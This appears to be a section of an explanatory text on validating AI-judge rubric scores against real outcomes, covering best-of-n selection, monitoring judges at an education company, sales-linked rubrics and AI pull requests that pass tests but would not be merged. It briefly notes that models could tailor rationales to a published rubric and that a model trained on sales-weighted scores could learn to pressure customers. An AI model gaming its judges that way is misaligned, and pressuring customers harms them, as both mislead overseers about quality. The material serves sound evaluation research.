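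MagicSchool, which makes an educational tool, used deliberately bad answers to test the automated judges that monitor its AI output for teachers and pupils. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the judges' warnings were originally correct. The share rose to 49% after the company softened the rubrics, chose a suitable model for each check and issued a warning only when every repeated run failed an answer. These changes could also have hidden serious failures, so the company tested the judges on a set of egregious examples, and all 21 automated checks caught every one. This is good evidence that the more lenient judges still catch blatant failures, but it doesn't show how many moderate ones they now miss.

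Controlled pairs also test only for faults that someone already suspects. In Soumik's experiments, format bias was larger than position bias for every judge, although researchers had paid it little attention. A team that relied on the earlier literature might have swapped the order of the answers, found no problem and never tried removing the headings. Teams can get ideas for new pairs by reading answers with surprisingly high scores, or experts' written reasons for disagreeing with the judge.

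The pairs become less informative once developers tune the judge on them, because the judge may learn to handle only those edits. The team should hold some pairs back and write new ones from time to time. Publishing the rubric creates a similar problem. Chang and colleagues warn that models could learn to tailor their rationales to it, and they suggest keeping some versions private.

Finally, a test of substance requires someone to know which version is better. An editor can correct Briefing B only because diverting the ambulances is assumed to be right. In a real emergency, the hospital's own physicians might disagree about whether to divert them, and the right answer might become clear only after the manager had acted.

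## Checking whether scores predict results and improve decisions

Once the manager has acted, the hospital can find out how long ambulances waited and whether any patients came to harm. A team can compare these results with the scores the briefings received beforehand. The results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the briefings, so the comparison can expose a mistake that the judge, the experts and the rubric's author all share.

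### A definition from computer simulation

Simulations of factories or fire departments pose a similar problem, because they can run without errors and still mislead the people who rely on them. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) divides the checking into stages. Verification tests whether the program does what its designers intended, conceptual validation tests whether its assumptions are reasonable, and operational validation tests whether its output has "a satisfactory range of accuracy for the model's intended purpose". An earlier tutorial by Sargent traces the general idea to a 1979 definition by Schlesinger and colleagues.

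The equivalent questions for a rubric score are whether the judge applies the rubric correctly, whether the criteria suit the quality they are meant to measure, and whether the score is accurate enough for the decision it will inform. Sargent advises setting the required accuracy before building the model, or very soon after. A model can be valid under some conditions and invalid under others, so a score that works on ordinary nights may fail during an epidemic.

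Sargent calls the chance of rejecting a valid model the model builder's risk and the chance of accepting an invalid one the model user's risk, and insists on keeping the second small. The usual statistical test starts from the assumption that the model is valid, and a small sample is rarely enough to reject that assumption. A hospital that tries a score on ten briefings and finds no significant error therefore has very little evidence that the score is valid.

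A related idea in educational testing is predictive validity, which is how well scores predict a later outcome. For example, admission test scores may predict first-year grades. Concurrent validity is similar, but the outcome is measured at about the same time as the score. Neither guarantees operational validity. For example, a scale that reads two kilograms heavy predicts true weight almost perfectly, but an airline using it would charge excess baggage fees for some suitcases within the limit.

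### Setting up the test

The team should first name the decision, the outcome and the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose the hospital wants to send briefings that score at least 0.7 straight to the manager and have a physician check the rest. The decision is whether to check a briefing, and the outcome is whether its advice turns out to be bad. A needless check wastes a physician's time, while sending a bad briefing unchecked may harm patients.

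The team should then freeze the rubric, the judge and the threshold, and record every score before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, someone who knows which nights went badly can adjust the threshold until the scores seem to have predicted them.

Suppose 100 of the next 1,000 briefings give bad advice: 40 of the 800 that score at least 0.7 (5%) and 60 of the 200 that score lower (30%). Higher scores then go with better advice.

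Whether the hospital should use the score depends on the alternatives. Let one check cost 1 unit and a missed bad briefing cost 50, and suppose physicians catch every bad briefing they check:

| Policy | Checks | Bad briefings missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Check 200 at random | 200 | 80 | 4,200 |
| Check the 200 with low scores | 200 | 40 | 2,200 |
| Check all | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

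Using the score to choose which briefings to check is much better than choosing at random, but checking every briefing can cost less than half as much as using the score. If a missed bad briefing costs $c$ units, using the score costs $200 + 40c$ units and is the cheapest policy only when $c$ is between about 3 and 20.

A fair comparison of policies needs random assignment. On quiet nights, briefings may be easier to write and patients may do well whatever the manager reads, so scores and outcomes can rise together even if the briefings help no one. The hospital could randomly assign each shift to one of two policies and compare the outcomes.

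### A good ranking and a bad choice

Developers often use best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and they use the one that the judge scores highest. A judge's overall correlation with the truth can be a very poor guide to how well it picks the best answer.

Suppose a hundred briefings differ in usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The best is worth 0.90, the next three are worth 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the other 96 are worth less. The judge ranks those 96 perfectly but puts the top four in reverse order. Two of the four are three places out and two are one place out, so the squared errors add up to 20, and the rank correlation is

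$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{100 \times (100^2 - 1)} = 0.9999$$

Yet the judge chooses the briefing with a usefulness of 0.68. Its choice loss, the usefulness of the best briefing minus that of the chosen one, is 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22. Picking at random from the top four would lose only 0.16 on average. But a judge that always put the best briefing first and ranked the other 99 at random would have a choice loss of zero, despite an average correlation of about 0.03.

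Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses the same four values to illustrate the problem, then measures it on real answers. The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

Each term is an average usefulness. When the judge chooses among the top four in the example, recovery is (0.68 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425), or about −40%. If the judge had given all four the same score and picked one at random, recovery would be zero on average.

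### Four answers to each of 5,000 prompts

Landesberg had GPT-5 score, from 0 to 100, four answers by Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. But GPT-5 picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Its picks achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have achieved.

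Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge whose scores follow this pattern will correlate with the reference even if it can't distinguish between the four answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

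These figures show how little of the overall correlation was relevant to the choice. The part that comes from differences within prompts is

$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} = 0.06$$

where 0.26 and 0.19 are the shares of variance within prompts. The other 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts had better answers on average.

Ties made the choice harder, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs. When Landesberg had it compare the two answers directly in 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Those pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which inflated both recovery figures. The gain also doesn't always carry over to larger sets. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

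Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The best judge recovered most of the possible gain, so the problem is not inherent in using a judge, and newer models may do better still. The correlation within prompts is a useful guide to recovery but cannot replace measuring it, since GPT-4.1 mini had a higher correlation than Claude Sonnet 4 but recovered less of the gain.

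When Landesberg rescaled the scores to match the reference more closely, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed. Rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can't change which answer comes first. A team can therefore use a statistical correction to estimate a system's average quality accurately and still choose badly among its answers.

The test answers should be as close to each other in quality as the answers the judge will choose between. Adding the deliberately bad answers to the main test raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge had not improved. In a pilot with several answers from one model, the correlation was 0.70 and recovery only 2.2%, but the pilot had 24 prompts.

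Landesberg used reference scores from an earlier project as stand-ins for true quality. The study therefore measures how well judges choose, according to those scores. It didn't track what happened to anyone who used the answers.

### Which rubric scores go with sales

In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants chat with parents and sell them help in finding a partner for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human consultants on seven qualities, each from 1 to 5. Payment records showed that 25 of the conversations led to a sale.

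| Quality | Rank correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Product accuracy | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the first two qualities correlated significantly with sales after a correction for testing seven. The total score had a weaker correlation than either, probably because it included qualities unrelated to sales. Chen and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. Giving pacing 40% of the weight and memory none raised the total's correlation to 0.35. They had chosen those weights using an earlier pilot, so this was partly a test on new data.

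Chen and colleagues suggest that asking about needs and not rushing the customer build trust, while a good memory only shows technical ability. The data fit this explanation loosely. Empathy should also build trust, but its correlation was small and almost the same as product accuracy's. The correlation for memory is also uncertain, because with 58 usable conversations it could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.27.

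A confounder, a factor that affects both scores and outcomes, can produce a false result. In the pilot, the confounder was whether the consultant was human or AI. Humans made all three sales, while the ten AI conversations scored well for memory but led to no sales. As a result, the 11 conversations without a sale scored higher on average than the three with one (2.70 against 2.48), which made high scores look bad for sales. In the larger study, which covered only human consultants, conversations that led to a sale scored higher.

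Longer conversations don't explain the link between pacing and sales. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of messages, each extra point for pacing went with 3.18 times the odds of a sale, compared with 2.71 times before the adjustment. They could not adjust for how keen the parent was to buy at the start. Parents who already want to buy rarely object, which makes any consultant's pacing look good.

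Two features of the design may also have strengthened the correlations. The conversations that led to sales came from a set of 170 that the researchers call "golden", while those that didn't came from the general records and had to be longer. The judge scored whole conversations, which may have revealed that the customer was about to pay. Scoring only the first half of each conversation would better test whether the scores predict sales.

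Even if the link is real, its practical value is uncertain. Only about 0.5% of the platform's conversations led to a sale, so at 3.18 times the odds, the chance of a sale would be about 1.7%. Chen and colleagues also revised the AI consultant's instructions, and its pacing score rose from 1.60 to 2.70. They have not shown that the revision increased sales, which would require randomly assigning customers to the old and new versions.

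### Warnings worth an analyst's time

MagicSchool uses its judges for a narrower decision, choosing what analysts should review. Rohlfs and colleagues report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the judges marked about 140,000 responses as failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. In one incident, a supplier upgraded the model behind a judge, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day.

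The company tested its 21 revised judges on 2,482 artificial cases. The original judges had raised 4,002 warnings on those cases, of which 24 were correct. The revised judges raised 88, of which 43 were correct. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 49%. An analyst would have to read about 167 of the old warnings to find one real failure, compared with about two of the new ones.

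These judges run in production, but the precision figures come from the artificial cases, which the company had also used to choose its settings. The company checked the new warnings entirely by hand but the old ones partly with fixed rules. Thirty of the 43 confirmed failures were cut-off or malformed responses, so the result is weaker evidence about the judges that assess safety or teaching quality.

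Precision alone would be easy to raise by warning only about the most obvious failures. The planted severe failures, all of which the revised judges caught, guard against this. There were 570 of them, with 12 to 79 for each judge. If a judge catches all $n$ of its planted cases, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is

$$0.025^{1/n}$$

If a check catches all 12 failures in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate still extends down to 73.5%, so it could miss a quarter of similar failures. If it catches 79 out of 79, the lower limit is 95.4%.

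More planted cases of the same kind would narrow that interval, but they would not show how many ordinary failures the judges miss, because the team made each case unmistakable and dropped the borderline ones. Most of the revised judges give a warning only if several runs, up to five, all mark the response as failing. Suppose a single run marks a blatant failure as failing 99% of the time and a moderate one 70% of the time. If the runs are independent, all five catch the blatant failure 95% of the time ($0.99^5$) but the moderate one only 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). Repeated runs usually make similar errors, so the real drop in detecting moderate failures would be smaller, but planted cases this blatant could not reveal it.

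To estimate what the judges miss, people would have to read a random sample of real responses that produced no warning. Rohlfs and colleagues argue that real failures are too rare to measure this way, and that analysts' time is the scarcer resource. Their argument is reasonable for judges that guide product changes, since a separate system alerts teachers to dangerous messages in real time. It would not justify using the same settings in the alert system.

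### Code that passes its tests

Software projects allow a clearer comparison between scores and people's decisions, although the scores come from automated tests rather than rubrics or language-model judges. The tests run the code and check whether it behaves as expected. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the proposed change, known as a pull request.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The model's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

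A person would need an estimated 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four code changes that passed, whereas the original developers took 1.3 hours on average to complete the tasks. A study that counts only merges would treat all four as failures, although a developer might have saved time by starting from one of them. The choice of outcome can therefore change the conclusion even when everyone agrees on the faults.

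In the larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents without being told who had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

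METR counted that 68% as a full score. If maintainers approve 34% of an agent's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. On average, the agents' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below their test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes had poor style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

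METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends against using the benchmark because of contamination, meaning models may have seen the tasks in training.

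Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests for one specific change, so the tests may fail a different but valid solution. This was uncommon in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems.

An automated test normally gives the same result on every run, and length or tone can't affect that result. Test results therefore differ from maintainers' judgments mainly because the tests leave things out, just as a rubric can lack a criterion, and a more reliable judge would not fix that.

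### Late, noisy and missing outcomes

Some outcomes take a long time to appear. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that their odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests. When merged, the ones that would need a fix looked almost the same as the rest, so a study that stopped there would have counted them all as successes. ValueBlindBench's investment scores don't require waiting for outcomes, but they also don't show which decisions will turn out well.

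Outcomes can also depend on things other than quality. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had previously accepted. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected* (2026) examined 717 pull requests and found that merge rates reflect both an agent's ability and each project's way of working.

Because of this kind of noise, a test needs many cases. Suppose 80% of nights go well when the manager reads a high-scoring briefing and 70% when the manager reads a low-scoring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital needs about 290 nights of each kind, or more than a year and a half of data.

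Outcomes may be available only for a selected group of answers. If the hospital uses only the briefings with the highest scores, it never learns what would have happened with the others. The scores of the briefings it uses are also close together, which lowers their correlation with outcomes. Psychologists call this effect range restriction, and Zhu describes a similar effect on reliability statistics. If scores and outcomes are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.50 over all briefings, the correlation is only about 0.23 among the top-scoring tenth, and the team might wrongly conclude that the score is useless.

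People's choices can also determine which outcomes a study records. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers keeping tasks out of a trial because they expected AI to speed them up, which would make AI seem less helpful than it was. Where it is safe, a team can reduce such problems by choosing some cases at random, for example by occasionally using a lower-scoring briefing that a physician has approved.

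### When the outcome is a poor stand-in

An outcome that is easy to record may not be the benefit people want. A merge means that a maintainer accepted a change, not that the change works as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. On the main task, nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower. Fourteen also changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention.

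Sales are an even weaker measure of benefit. In the matchmaking study, half of the "golden" conversations showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. Human consultants regularly pressed customers with claims of scarcity, and some elderly parents bought on impulse late at night. A rubric weighted to predict sales could reward this pressure, and a model trained on its scores could learn to use more of it.

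Chen and colleagues add limits to prevent the worst cases. A consultant who keeps selling after three refusals gets the lowest mark for pacing and a total score of no more than 2.4 out of 5. Any failure on a separate set of safety tests also blocks a new version of the AI consultant, whatever its other scores. A better outcome measure, such as whether customers still want the service three months later, would also help.

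The hospital could make the same mistake with waiting times. Diverting ambulances usually shortens the queue in its own emergency department, so a rubric tuned to that queue would favour diversion even when neighbouring hospitals are fuller. The team would also have to follow the diverted patients to find out whether a briefing led to the right decision.
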